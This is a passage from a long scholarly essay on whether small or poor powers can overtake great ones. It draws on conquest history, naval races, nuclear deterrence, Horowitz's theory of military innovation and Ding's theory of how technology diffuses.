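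Centralisation made this easier. Once he had seized Atahualpa, Pizarro could give orders to an empire used to obeying one man. Hoffman notes that the Spaniards had much more trouble with peoples without such a ruler. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, learned to ride, killed a Spanish governor in 1598 and destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory over the next few years.

### Does Albuquerque's success answer the objection about disease?

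Kokotajlo's main reply about smallpox is, correctly, that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries, and Hoffman makes the same argument against attributing European expansion to disease. Albuquerque's opponents also had steel, horses and cannon, sometimes more cannon than he had.

Albuquerque's success shows that a small European force could win battles and take cities without an epidemic. It does not show that Cortés or Pizarro could have, because he had the easier task of taking harbours that his ships could reach and supply, while they overthrew the governments of millions of people far inland. In these three cases the Europeans conquered whole empires where there had been epidemics, and only ports where there had not. One would expect this if disease mattered a great deal, but also if horses and steel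 did, since the Aztecs and Incas lacked both and the Indians had them, so these three cases cannot separate the two explanations.

Albuquerque's record was also worse than Kokotajlo suggests. Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to capture Aden that year. Aden guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt and the Mediterranean by that route. He had also been badly wounded in January 1510 while taking part in a disastrous attack on Calicut, in south-west India. He was a royal governor who could expect a fleet from Portugal almost every year, so he is a poor example of a small group acting alone.

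A small force with better ships and some local help could still seize valuable places from much larger societies and keep them, even when no epidemic had weakened its opponents. The claim that it could take over the societies themselves rests on Mexico and Peru, where disease, civil conflict and huge Indigenous armies were all present.

### Hoffman's tournament

Gunpowder came from China, and in 1500 the Ottomans made excellent cannon. Hoffman argues that western Europeans later pulled ahead because their rulers were in a tournament, a contest in which competitors make enormous efforts for a prize that only some of them can win. The prize could be land, money, glory or victory for their religion.

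In Hoffman's model two rulers choose how much to spend on war. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total, as in Hirshleifer's contest with decisiveness set at 1. Rulers differ in the political cost of raising each unit of resources, which is high if taxes provoke revolts or if local lords keep the money. When both fight,

total military spending = value of the prize ÷ (political cost for ruler 1 + political cost for ruler 2)

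Each ruler must also pay a fixed cost to have an army or navy at all. The weaker ruler will stay out of the contest unless the prize is large enough that a small chance of winning it is worth that cost. In these hypothetical cases, the prize is worth 100.

| Political costs | Total spending | Weaker ruler's chance | Highest fixed cost at which both fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
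| 4 and 4 | 12.5 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 and 4 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Rulers with similarly low costs fight often and spend heavily, as western European kings did. Rulers with similarly high costs also fight often but spend much less. Hoffman thinks this describes eighteenth-century India, where war was constant and armies quickly adopted new weapons, but most innovations came from Europe. When one ruler is much stronger, the neighbours usually give up, so there is little war or spending. China was much stronger than its neighbours for long periods.

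Military spending improves weapons because armies learn by using them. The more rulers spend, the more chances they have to discover a better gun or drill, which their rivals then copy. This continues only if the technology has room to improve, as gunpowder weapons did in 1500 and archery on horseback largely did not. China directed much of its military effort at steppe nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use, so it had less reason to keep developing guns.

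Military budgets fit the tournament model. In the 1780s Britain spent about 12 per cent of its GDP on war and France about 7 per cent. Hoffman estimates that military spending per person, relative to wages, was at least 2.4 times as high in France as in China and 3.2 times as high in Britain. But these figures are from more than 250 years after Cortés. The tournament explains the growth of the European lead better than it explains the first conquests. Pizarro's greatest advantages were horses and steel blades, which people all over Eurasia had used for many centuries.

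Hoffman also defines technology very broadly. His "gunpowder technology" includes swords, training, supply, administration and anything else that made victory more likely. He has a good reason, since guns are of little use to an untrained crew. But he then counts as technology much of what Kokotajlo would call experience, and the claim that technology won the wars becomes almost true by definition.

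### Did Europeans hold their Asian ports on sufferance?

Jason Sharman, a political scientist, rejects the idea that Europeans had a general military advantage. In *Myths of military revolution* he points out that overseas expeditions lacked the large professional armies used in European wars. His book *Empires of the Weak* argues that Europeans expanded as much by deferring to strong rulers as by dominating weak ones. Their trading rights in Asia and Africa depended largely on those rulers' goodwill, as Times Higher Education's review of the book also stresses. The Portuguese, for example, paid China rent for their settlement at Macau, and Japan expelled them in 1639.

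Sharman argues that Europeans had no significant general advantage on land over Asian or African opponents until the late eighteenth century. They ruled the sea largely because the great Asian states did not try to. China had sent fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, and Japan shipped more than 100,000 soldiers to Korea in the 1590s. These states had the means to build ocean-going navies, but they got most of their revenue from land and faced most of their enemies there. The Mughals, who ruled most of India by the late seventeenth century, found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy against them.

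"By default" is a little too strong, because some rulers did try to drive the Portuguese out. In 1509, at Diu in north-western India, 18 Portuguese ships defeated a fleet from Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut. In 1538 the Ottomans sent the century's largest Indian Ocean expedition against the Portuguese, and it failed too. But Sharman is right that no Asian great power kept up the effort for long, and a king who sees war at sea as a problem for merchants won't commit most of his strength to it.

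Some Asian rulers later defeated European forces through sustained effort. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel*, an article on Oman and the Zheng family's maritime empire in China, concludes that European technology gave sailors an advantage, but one that could be overcome. The Omanis, who countered the Europeans partly by copying their ships, took Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650 and Mombasa in 1698. Zheng Chenggong (Koxinga) landed on Taiwan in 1661 with about 25,000 men and forced the Dutch out after a nine-month siege.

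Hoffman and Sharman disagree less about 1511 than about 1750. Both accept that the Portuguese had better warships, and neither thinks they could have conquered China or northern India. Sharman's evidence matters more for the question of small powers, because it shows that Portugal did well only where great powers made little effort to oppose it.

### The Dutch Republic against Spain

The Dutch faced a great power that did care. Their revolt against the king of Spain began in 1568 and lasted until 1648, with a truce from 1609 to 1621. The rebel provinces had about 1.5 million people in 1600, while Spain had about eight million. Spain's king also ruled much of Italy, the southern Netherlands, a silver-rich American empire and, from 1580 to 1640, Portugal.

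On land, the Dutch used flooding and fortifications to survive. Low, thick ramparts withstood cannon far better than medieval walls, so the Spanish army had to besiege one town at a time. In 1574 the rebels broke the dikes and sailed flat-bottomed boats across the flooded fields to relieve Leiden. Ostend, which the Dutch could supply by sea, held out for more than three years before it fell in 1604. By then both sides had tens of thousands of soldiers, many of them foreigners, so the Dutch war was not a case of a small army defeating a large one.

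The Dutch soon became the stronger side at sea. They had thousands of merchant ships, including the fluyt, a cheap cargo vessel that needed only a small crew. This merchant fleet gave them sailors, shipyards and profits. In 1628 Piet Hein used 31 ships to capture a Spanish silver fleet off Cuba, taking enough to pay the Dutch army for about eight months. In September 1639 Maarten Tromp, with fewer than 20 ships, attacked a Spanish fleet of about 70 and chased it to the English coast. The Dutch assembled around 100 ships there within about a month, then destroyed much of the Spanish fleet.

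The Dutch could do this because they were rich. Their incomes per head were among the highest in the world, and by the 1640s the province of Holland could borrow at about 5 per cent a year. The Spanish crown had far more total revenue but also spent it on wars against the Ottomans, England and France. It stopped paying its creditors in 1575, 1596, 1607, 1627 and 1647. After the 1575 default, unpaid Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, and provinces that had stayed loyal joined the revolt for a time.

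Trade also paid for war in Asia. In 1602 the Dutch government gave the United East India Company (VOC), which was owned by private shareholders, a monopoly on trade with Asia and the right to build forts, raise troops and make treaties. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, later its governor-general, told the directors in 1614 that the company could not trade without war or make war without trade. Sharman cites a seventeenth-century English observer who thought the VOC could send out 40 or 50 warships and 30,000 soldiers. It took many of Portugal's ports, including Malacca, which it captured in 1641 with help from the neighbouring sultanate of Johor.

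The Dutch therefore held Spain off, conquered much of Portugal's network in Asia and were the world's leading commercial power for several decades. This is a clear case of a small power outmatching a great one, but not of a poor power beating a rich one. Portugal is not a good example of that either, because although it was small and had much less total wealth than the Asian empires, it never won a long war against any of them.

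Even at their richest, the Dutch could not match a much larger neighbour on land. In 1672 Louis XIV's France, with about ten times their population, overran several of their provinces in a few weeks. The Dutch stopped the French army by again flooding their own farmland.

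## Why have some modern weapons favoured rich states and others weak ones?

The Dutch Republic could match Spain at sea because it had the money for warships and a merchant fleet that trained sailors. Modern weapons vary widely in price. In 1906 a new battleship cost nearly £2 million, while a torpedo that could sink it cost less than a thousandth as much. But who gains from a weapon depends on more than its price, because armies and navies may also have to change how they work. The political scientist Michael Horowitz combined both requirements, money and organisational change, into a theory of who adopts new ways of fighting.

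### Money and organisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs both the money to acquire an innovation and an organisation that can adjust to it. Together these make up its adoption capacity. As the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* sets out the theory, a state succeeds only if it passes two tests:

money available > money required, and organisational capacity > organisational change required

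The money a state needs to adopt a military technology depends mostly on the cost per unit. It needs less if the technology has civilian uses, because businesses then pay for much of the development. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted them, while stealth aircraft have no civilian buyers. The organisational change needed depends on how much a force must alter its recruitment, training and tactics, and on whose careers suffer.

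Organisation can matter even when everyone has the same equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz notes that every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move troops quickly.

Expensive innovations should therefore favour rich states. Innovations that require great organisational change should give a longer lead to whoever masters them, and large, established forces may be slow to make such changes. Three of Horowitz's four cases fit in a table.

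| | Little organisational change | Great organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost** | Nuclear weapons: rich states gain, and other rich states can follow | Aircraft carriers: a very few states gain a long lead |
| **Low cost** | None of his cases (a shoulder-fired missile might fit): the weapon spreads fast and nobody leads for long | Suicide bombing: young, flexible groups gain |

His fourth case, the battle fleets of the early twentieth century, falls in the middle on both counts.

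Aircraft carriers have stayed rare because it is difficult to run a ship, its aircraft and its escorts together. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on it for about twenty years and was only starting to become competent. It commissioned its third carrier in 2025. Most countries have preferred countermeasures such as submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

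By contrast, suicide bombing costs little but is hard to organise. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb. But a group must recruit people who will kill themselves and rebuild its training around them. Al-Qaeda had money and weapons, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, before it bombed two American embassies in 1998. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which already had their own ways of fighting, did not adopt the method. Suicide bombing has helped weak groups hold off a great power. American troops left Lebanon a few months after a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983.

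The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz's theory treats adoption as yes or no. Horowitz sets the standard so high that France, which operates a carrier, does not count as a successful adopter. The theory also ignores quantity. The Pope's Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, but we cannot judge their relative power from that. Quantity decided the most famous naval race of the twentieth century because both sides could build the new ships.

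### How the Dreadnought gave Germany a second chance

A typical battleship of 1900 had four 12-inch guns, an assortment of smaller ones and piston engines that drove it at 15 to 18 knots. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side. Its steam turbines could sustain almost 21 knots without the breakdowns common in older engines. *Pre-war Battleship Design*, from 1914-1918-online, recounts that critics accused Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, of throwing away Britain's lead. Britain had more of the older battleships than any other country, so it lost the most when they became obsolete.

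Germany was already a great power on land, but its navy was much weaker than Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet two thirds the size of the British one, enough for a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Horowitz argues that the Dreadnought helped Germany gain on Britain after a slow start, because Germany had no large, ageing fleet to replace or defend.

For a few years Britain and Germany were close in the number of new large armoured ships. In July 1909 Britain's navy minister told Parliament that Germany had provided for 14 since late 1905 and Britain for 12 (Hansard, 1909). But his count began just after Britain had ordered the Dreadnought and three battlecruisers, which were faster ships with big guns and thinner armour. Including these four ships, Britain led by 16 to 14.

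Brown's *The Surface Fleets of World War I* (1989) lists the ships each country launched and the money it approved for shipbuilding. The table shows the total number of battleships launched from 1906 onwards.

| End of year | British battleships | German battleships | British shipbuilding budget | German shipbuilding budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 8 | 7 | £15.8m | £10.2m |
| 1910 | 11 | 8 | £20.4m | £11.4m |
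| 1911 | 16 | 11 | £22.9m | £11.7m |
| 1912 | 20 | 12 | £21.7m | £11.5m |
| 1913 | 23 | 15 | £22.2m | £11.0m |
| 1914 | 26 | 16 | £25.4m | £10.3m |

The budgets cover somewhat different items, so they are only a rough guide. The table also leaves out battlecruisers, of which Britain had launched four and Germany one by the end of 1909. But it shows how close Germany came and how quickly Britain pulled away again.

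In 1909 the British public panicked over German shipbuilding, and the government responded with a huge building programme and a budget that raised taxes to pay for it and for social reforms. Germany found it much harder to raise revenue, partly because of domestic politics, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Counting ships under construction, it had 45 to Germany's 26, which is also a ratio of about 1.7 to 1.

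The two naval budgets were in almost the same ratio. According to figures Winston Churchill gave Parliament (Hansard 1912), Germany planned to spend £21.5 million on its navy in 1911–12 and Britain £36.25 million, after adjustments to make the totals comparable.

Yet Brown reckons that Germany's industrial production had drawn level with Britain's by 1914, and Germany made more than twice as much steel. It also spent more than Britain on its armed forces overall, but it had France and Russia on its borders and gave most of the money to the army. According to Weir's *The Origins of German Seapower* (1982), the German parliament shifted its budget priorities back to the army in 1912. Britain was an island with a small army, so it could spend much more on ships. It also had a larger shipbuilding industry, while Germany depended on how fast one firm, Krupp, could make big guns.

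The Dreadnought made Britain's old ships obsolete, but Britain still had the income and shipyards to replace them. It also gained time by moving first, since Germany did not launch its first four ships of the new type until 1908. A critic in The Spectator argued that year that Britain should have waited for other navies to lay down new designs and then built better ones faster. The historian John Brooks makes a similar case, which Ross examines in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*. But American, Italian and Japanese designers had already been thinking about ships armed only with big guns, so Britain's old fleet would probably have lost its value within a few years anyway.

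### The torpedo and the Jeune École

France had tried a cheaper way to challenge Britain. In the 1880s Admiral Théophile Aube led a group of reforming officers known as the Jeune École, or "young school". They wanted to attack British battleships with small, fast torpedo boats, and to send cruisers against merchant ships. British ships carried more than half of the world's sea trade, but the loss of even a few might frighten insurers and make trade too expensive.

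Torpedo boats were so much cheaper than battleships that a navy could lose many of them for each battleship they sank and still lose less money than its enemy. But the boats had to get close, since early torpedoes had a range of only a few hundred metres, and the boats were too small to work well in rough seas.

In the 1890s Britain answered with the torpedo-boat destroyer, a larger and faster vessel with enough guns to sink torpedo boats before they reached the battleships. It also carried torpedoes, so it could do the same job as France's cheap torpedo boats, and it could stay with a fleet at sea. Britain could afford more of these vessels than anyone else. By Brown's figures, it launched 172 destroyers between 1906 and 1914, to Germany's 122. In 1908, according to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1908-9* (1908), Britain had 41 submarines and Germany had one.

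The plan to attack trade became expensive too. A cruiser that hunted merchant ships had to be fast, travel long distances and survive a fight with the old battleships that Britain kept overseas. Ross explains that French cruisers therefore became very large and immensely expensive, and often needed bigger crews than battleships.

The torpedo still changed naval war. Fisher believed it let small, poorly funded navies threaten battleships, and he wanted submarines to guard British waters while fast, heavily armed cruisers protected the empire. Because of the torpedo, the Royal Navy gave up its plan for a close blockade of German ports and instead closed the exits from the North Sea. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three old British cruisers in little more than an hour, killing over 1,400 men.

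A weaker navy could use torpedoes to keep a stronger one away from its coast, but not to reopen its own trade, because Britain could maintain the blockade from a distance. German submarines later came much closer to achieving what the Jeune École had wanted. They sank merchant ships at an alarming rate in early 1917, until Britain began to send the ships across the Atlantic in convoys escorted by destroyers.

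### Nuclear weapons as an equaliser

A nuclear weapon allows a weak state to threaten a great power's cities without first defeating its army. In his book *The Balance of Terror*, the French general Pierre Gallois argued around 1960 that a medium-sized country could therefore deter the Soviet Union with a much smaller arsenal. It only had to be able to destroy more than the country was worth to the attacker. Put as a formula, an attack makes sense only if

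value of the conquest > chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation

Suppose a conquest is worth $200 billion to a great power and the victim's missiles could do $10 trillion of damage. The great power should hold back if it thinks the chance that the victim will fire them is more than 2 per cent. Doubling the great power's own arsenal makes no difference unless it can destroy the missiles first or shoot them down. The number of weapons therefore matters much less than it did in the Dreadnought race.

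Gallois also doubted that one country would risk its own destruction to protect another, so he thought France needed its own bomb. The United States offers such protection to many allies, and several have accepted it instead of building nuclear weapons. South Korea, for example, gave up a nuclear weapons programme after receiving an American guarantee.

North Korea and Pakistan are the poorest countries with nuclear weapons. The warhead figures below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military stockpiles, including stored warheads, for January 2025. The spending figures are estimates for 2024 by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The figure for North Korea is especially uncertain because the country is so secretive.

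| Country | Nuclear warheads | Spending on nuclear weapons in a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | $56.8 billion |
| India | about 180 | $2.6 billion |
| Pakistan | about 170 | $1.1 billion |
| North Korea | about 50 | $0.6 billion |

The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's national income is less than 2 per cent of South Korea's. Twenty years of North Korea's nuclear budget would not buy one of the newest American aircraft carriers, which cost about $13 billion. Pakistan has roughly a sixth of India's population and a tenth of its economic output, but nearly as many nuclear warheads.

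These cases fit poorly with the theory that nuclear weapons, being expensive, should favour rich states. Horowitz answers that the cost has fallen as knowledge has spread, and that a state can pay it gradually, because even a few crude bombs give it enormous power, whereas half an aircraft carrier is useless. The Yale Review of International Studies argues from North Korea's example that a government that wants a weapon badly enough will find the money. Both points are probably right. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after Hiroshima, and many that could afford them have decided not to build them.

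Besides the cost, a state risks being attacked while it is still working on a bomb, as Iran was in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. North Korea had some protection while it developed its bomb because its artillery could hit Seoul, the South Korean capital. Even a finished arsenal deters only if some of it would survive a surprise attack, so North Korea puts missiles on mobile launchers. Its deterrent would weaken if an enemy could find them all, perhaps with the help of AI.

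### Why deterrence does not bring conquest or leadership

North Korea's rulers can plausibly threaten to use nuclear weapons against an army that is about to overthrow them, because they would have little left to lose. A threat to destroy Seoul unless the South hands over a province is much less believable, because American retaliation would probably end their rule. Nuclear weapons are also useless for occupying a country or collecting its taxes.

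Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear states were no better than others at using threats to gain territory or concessions. In 1999, a year after testing its first bombs, Pakistan sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir. India drove many of them back without invading Pakistan, and Pakistan withdrew the rest under American pressure. Pakistan's bombs may have discouraged India from widening the war, but they did not let Pakistan keep the territory it had taken.

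Deterrence also does not rule out limited attacks. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including air bases. Pakistan struck back, and the two sides agreed to stop after four days. This is consistent with Gallois's formula, because a victim is unlikely to start a nuclear war over damage it can survive.

A state can sometimes use a nuclear programme to get aid. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and help in obtaining two reactors if it froze its plutonium programme, though the deal later collapsed. But no state has become the leading power by building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. Nuclear weapons help a weak state hold off a great power more than any other modern weapon does, but they do little for its economy or its ability to govern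 other people.

### Are older organisations less flexible?

Horowitz's theory depends on whether we can tell in advance which organisations can change. If we call an army flexible only after it has adopted something new, the theory can't be proved wrong. To avoid this, his study of suicide bombing uses a group's age to judge how easily it can change. Older groups have more layers of command, and their senior members owe their standing to skills that a new method might make less valuable. Across 233 terrorist groups, he found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing.

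Gilli and Gilli reanalysed this case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory. One problem is that Horowitz calculated a group's age as the number of years between its founding and 2006. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore has an age of 23, and one that existed only in 2005 has an age of 1, although each lasted a year. The measure records when a group began, and later groups had more examples to imitate. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

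Andrea and Mauro Gilli preferred to measure flexibility by size, because some business research finds that large firms struggle with disruptive inventions. They also argued that groups choose suicide bombing because their enemies are well protected. When they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred enemy soldiers, Horowitz's measure was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis.

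Horowitz replied that they had misunderstood the theory. It predicts adoption from whether a group began before or after suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s, because earlier groups had already settled into other methods. He saw no theoretical reason for size to matter. He also pointed out that armoured vehicles have little to do with attacks on buses or police stations, and that the data on vehicles stopped in 2001, before suicide bombing became most common. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) counted about 77 per cent of suicide attacks as strikes on military, police or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

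The criticism of the age measure is convincing, because the measure can't separate a young group's flexibility from the influence of the period in which the group formed. The criticism weakens the wider theory much less, since the Gillis themselves accept that organisational problems slow the spread of other innovations, including drones. Age also works poorly as a measure for navies. The Royal Navy was one of the oldest in the world, yet it built the first dreadnought and, by Brown's account, had by far the most submarines and aircraft before the First World War. Another of Horowitz's indicators, how a force defines its main task, explains better than age why a navy devoted to battleships was slow to exploit the aircraft carrier.

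### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli use two cases to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought less than three years after Britain completed HMS Dreadnought. The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, at first with Russian engines.

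Their explanation is the complexity of modern weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Each part can affect others through heat, vibration, weight or electrical interference. With 300 parts there are about 45,000 possible pairs, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to discover which ones do, often by testing the machine until something fails. Much of what they learn stays in the experience of particular teams. A country does not gain that experience by stealing the drawings or by building only civilian products.

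This contradicts the common view that global trade and digital espionage let latecomers catch up cheaply. If the Gillis are right, a rich state with decades of experience has a more lasting advantage in complex weapons than Britain had in battleships. China has narrowed the gap since they wrote. It now fits its own engines to the J-20 and has built hundreds of the aircraft. But China has an enormous economy and spent decades on the problem, so its progress is little evidence that a small or poor state could do the same.

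A small rich state that cannot develop an advanced weapon itself can buy one. Norway and Israel both fly the American F-35, which neither could have developed alone. But they depend on the United States for spare parts and software, so this option is of little use to a state that wants to oppose its supplier.

Complexity also helps explain why poor states have managed to build nuclear weapons but not stealth fighters. A fighter has to compete with its enemy's best aircraft, while a bomb of 1940s design can still destroy a city. Pakistan and North Korea therefore didn't have to match the latest American warhead. Pakistan built its enrichment plants using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to North Korea.

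## Can a poorer economy overtake the leader after a technological revolution?

A poor state can hold off a great power with a nuclear bomb of 1940s design, but it cannot take that power's place without a larger or more productive economy. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1952 that being behind has an economic benefit, because a country that industrialises late can borrow in a few years technology that earlier industrialisers took decades to invent. The further behind it is, the more it can gain. This is usually called the advantages of backwardness.

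Late industrialisers still had to find substitutes for things they lacked. Germany had fewer private fortunes than Britain, so its large banks supplied long-term capital to industry. Russia in the 1890s was too poor for banks to do this, so the state raised money through taxes, much of it from peasants, and spent it on railways and heavy industry.

Gerschenkron's argument explains how a poor country can grow faster than a rich one, but not how it can overtake the rich one. The closer a follower gets to the leader, the less it has left to copy. To overtake, it has to adopt a better method that the leader has not adopted, even though the leader can usually afford it more easily.

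### Why a leader may turn down a better method

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses wages to explain how a poorer economy can overtake the leader. Workers in the leading country earn high wages because they are very productive with the old method. A new method that is less productive at first cannot cover those wages, but it may cover the lower wages of a poorer country.

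| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, old method | 100 | 60 |
| Wage | 100 | 60 |
| Cost per unit, old method | 1 | 1 |
| Output per worker, new method at first | 80 | 80 |
| Cost per unit, new method at first | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In these hypothetical figures, the cost per unit is the wage divided by output per worker. The new method would raise the leader's unit cost by a quarter and lower the follower's by a quarter, so only the follower's firms switch to it.

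The follower's workers then improve with practice. If their output rises by 2 a year while the leader's mature method improves by 0.5, the follower catches up in about 13 years. Its wages rise too, but by then it has experience that the old leader lacks.

Overtaking depends on how productive the new method is at first. If it starts at an output of 50 per worker, the follower's cost would be 1.2 and nobody would adopt it. If it starts at 110, the leader would adopt it immediately and probably keep its lead. In this example, the follower has a chance to overtake only if the method starts between 60 and 100.

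In the model, even a far-sighted firm in the leading country won't accept a few years of losses to switch to the new method, because its domestic rivals would soon learn whatever its workers learned without bearing those losses. Each firm therefore waits, and the country falls behind even though no firm has made a mistake. A government could avoid this by subsidising the new method, provided it picked the right one.

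The full model has two countries with equal workforces and two products, food and manufactures. At first the leader makes all the manufactures and the follower grows all the food, so their wages depend on what people buy:

leader's wage ÷ follower's wage = share of spending on manufactures ÷ share of spending on food

If people spend 62.5 per cent of their income on manufactures, the leader's wage is 1.67 times the follower's, as in the table. The follower adopts the new method and the leader does not if

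follower's wage ÷ leader's wage < starting output of new method ÷ leader's output with old method < 1

Here that is 0.6 < 0.8 < 1. If the new method eventually proves much better, the two countries swap places completely. The former leader then has the lower wages, and the next invention may let it retake the lead.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging:

- The wage gap between the two countries is large.
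- The new method starts out worse than the leader's mature one.
- Experience with the old method is of little use in the new one.
- The new method can eventually become much more productive than the old.

Their best historical example is Britain overtaking the Dutch Republic. In 1700 the Dutch produced $440 per head, at 1970 American prices, and the British $288. The Dutch already had profitable shipping, banking and trade, and saw little appeal in cotton spinning. By 1820 Britain was ahead, with $454 per head to the Dutch $400.

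America's overtaking of Britain fits the model less well. Britain's GDP per head was still higher in 1870, but American workers had long earned more than British workers, and historians often argue that American firms bought machinery because labour was so expensive. The model also has a poor record as a forecast. In 1993 its inventors thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, just as Japan's long stagnation was beginning. And since both countries in the model have the same number of workers, it doesn't show how a small state could overtake a large one.

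### Leading sectors or wide diffusion?

Many scholars have argued that great powers rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. According to this leading-sector theory, the first country to dominate these industries earns monopoly profits and uses them to pull ahead. The historian Paul Kennedy helped popularise the idea, according to a review published by the IMF (2024).

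The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the state that comes out ahead after a technological revolution is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. It need not have invented the technology or led the most glamorous industry. Ding made this argument in his thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which became a prize-winning book in 2024.

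A technology that spreads across much of the economy could matter more than one that transforms a single industry. For example, if a new industry makes up 5 per cent of an economy and doubles its productivity, total output rises by 5 per cent. A technology that raises productivity by only 20 per cent, but across 60 per cent of the economy, adds 12 per cent. The two theories also make different predictions that historians can check.

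| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | After decades of gradual adoption |
| Source of the advantage | Near-monopoly on innovation | Wider and faster use |
| Where productivity rises | Mainly in a few new industries | In many industries |
| Skills that matter most | Those of top scientists and inventors | Those of large numbers of ordinary engineers |

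Ding stresses ordinary engineers because each industry has to adapt a general-purpose technology to its own work. One inventor could design a steam engine, but every mine and mill needed someone to install and maintain it. Britain trained such people through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later did so through university degrees in computer science. For AI, Ding recommends training through community colleges and skill certificates, according to Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*.

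### Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions

Cotton is usually considered the leading sector of the First Industrial Revolution. Ding gives more weight to iron, which became cheap enough for British firms to use in machinery across many industries, as The Wire China reports. British growth accelerated well after the cotton boom began in the 1780s, which supports his view. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could make and repair machines.

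Germany is the harder case for the leading-sector theory. Before 1914 it led in chemical research and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the most productive large economy. American firms used machine tools, such as milling machines, to make metal parts so alike that workers could fit them together without filing each one. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American industry also widely used basic chemical processes.

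Germany had roughly matched Britain's industrial output by 1914, but Britain still produced more per head.

Japan is an especially useful test because the two theories predict different results. By the late 1980s it led the world in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chip, so according to the leading-sector theory it should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. American firms used computers in more of the economy, especially in services, and American universities trained many more software engineers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the following decade.

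Ding also compares rising powers by whether they are better at inventing or at using inventions. As ChinaTalk explains, a country has a "diffusion deficit" if it invents well but spreads inventions badly, and a "diffusion surplus" if it does the opposite. The United States of the late nineteenth century had a surplus and kept rising. The Soviet Union after the Second World War had a deficit, and its successes in science led many people to overrate its economy.

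Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, so Ding also tested statistically, across many more countries, whether those with better training in software engineering adopted computers more widely. The results support the theory, but richer countries can afford both more training and more computers, so it is hard to tell whether the training caused the adoption. Even if skills do help a technology spread, the test cannot show that wider use then makes a country the leading power.

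### What the reviewers dispute

Ding's critics mostly accept that invention has received too much attention. The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply by Ding, are more doubtful about the practical use of his theory.

Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. If the important one turns out to be green energy, a government that trained AI engineers will have prepared for the wrong revolution. Ding replies that researchers have ways to spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. Drezner also points out that the gains take decades to arrive, while politicians want results much sooner. Ding more or less concedes this and says it is the politicians' job to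 deal with it.

Good institutions are also hard to recognise before they succeed. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which arrangements work, because otherwise a reader can only infer from a country's success that its training system was right. Horowitz's theory of flexible armies has the same weakness. Wei and Solingen add that powerful interests can block a technology and a country may depend on foreign suppliers for it.

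David Kang argues more simply that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. He compares Japan's 130 million people in the 1990s with 350 million in the United States and concludes that each Japanese person would have had to produce three times as much as each American. The United States actually had around 250 million people in 1990, so twice as much would have been enough, but no large economy in modern times has had that large a lead over the United States in output per person. Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy after growth slowed.

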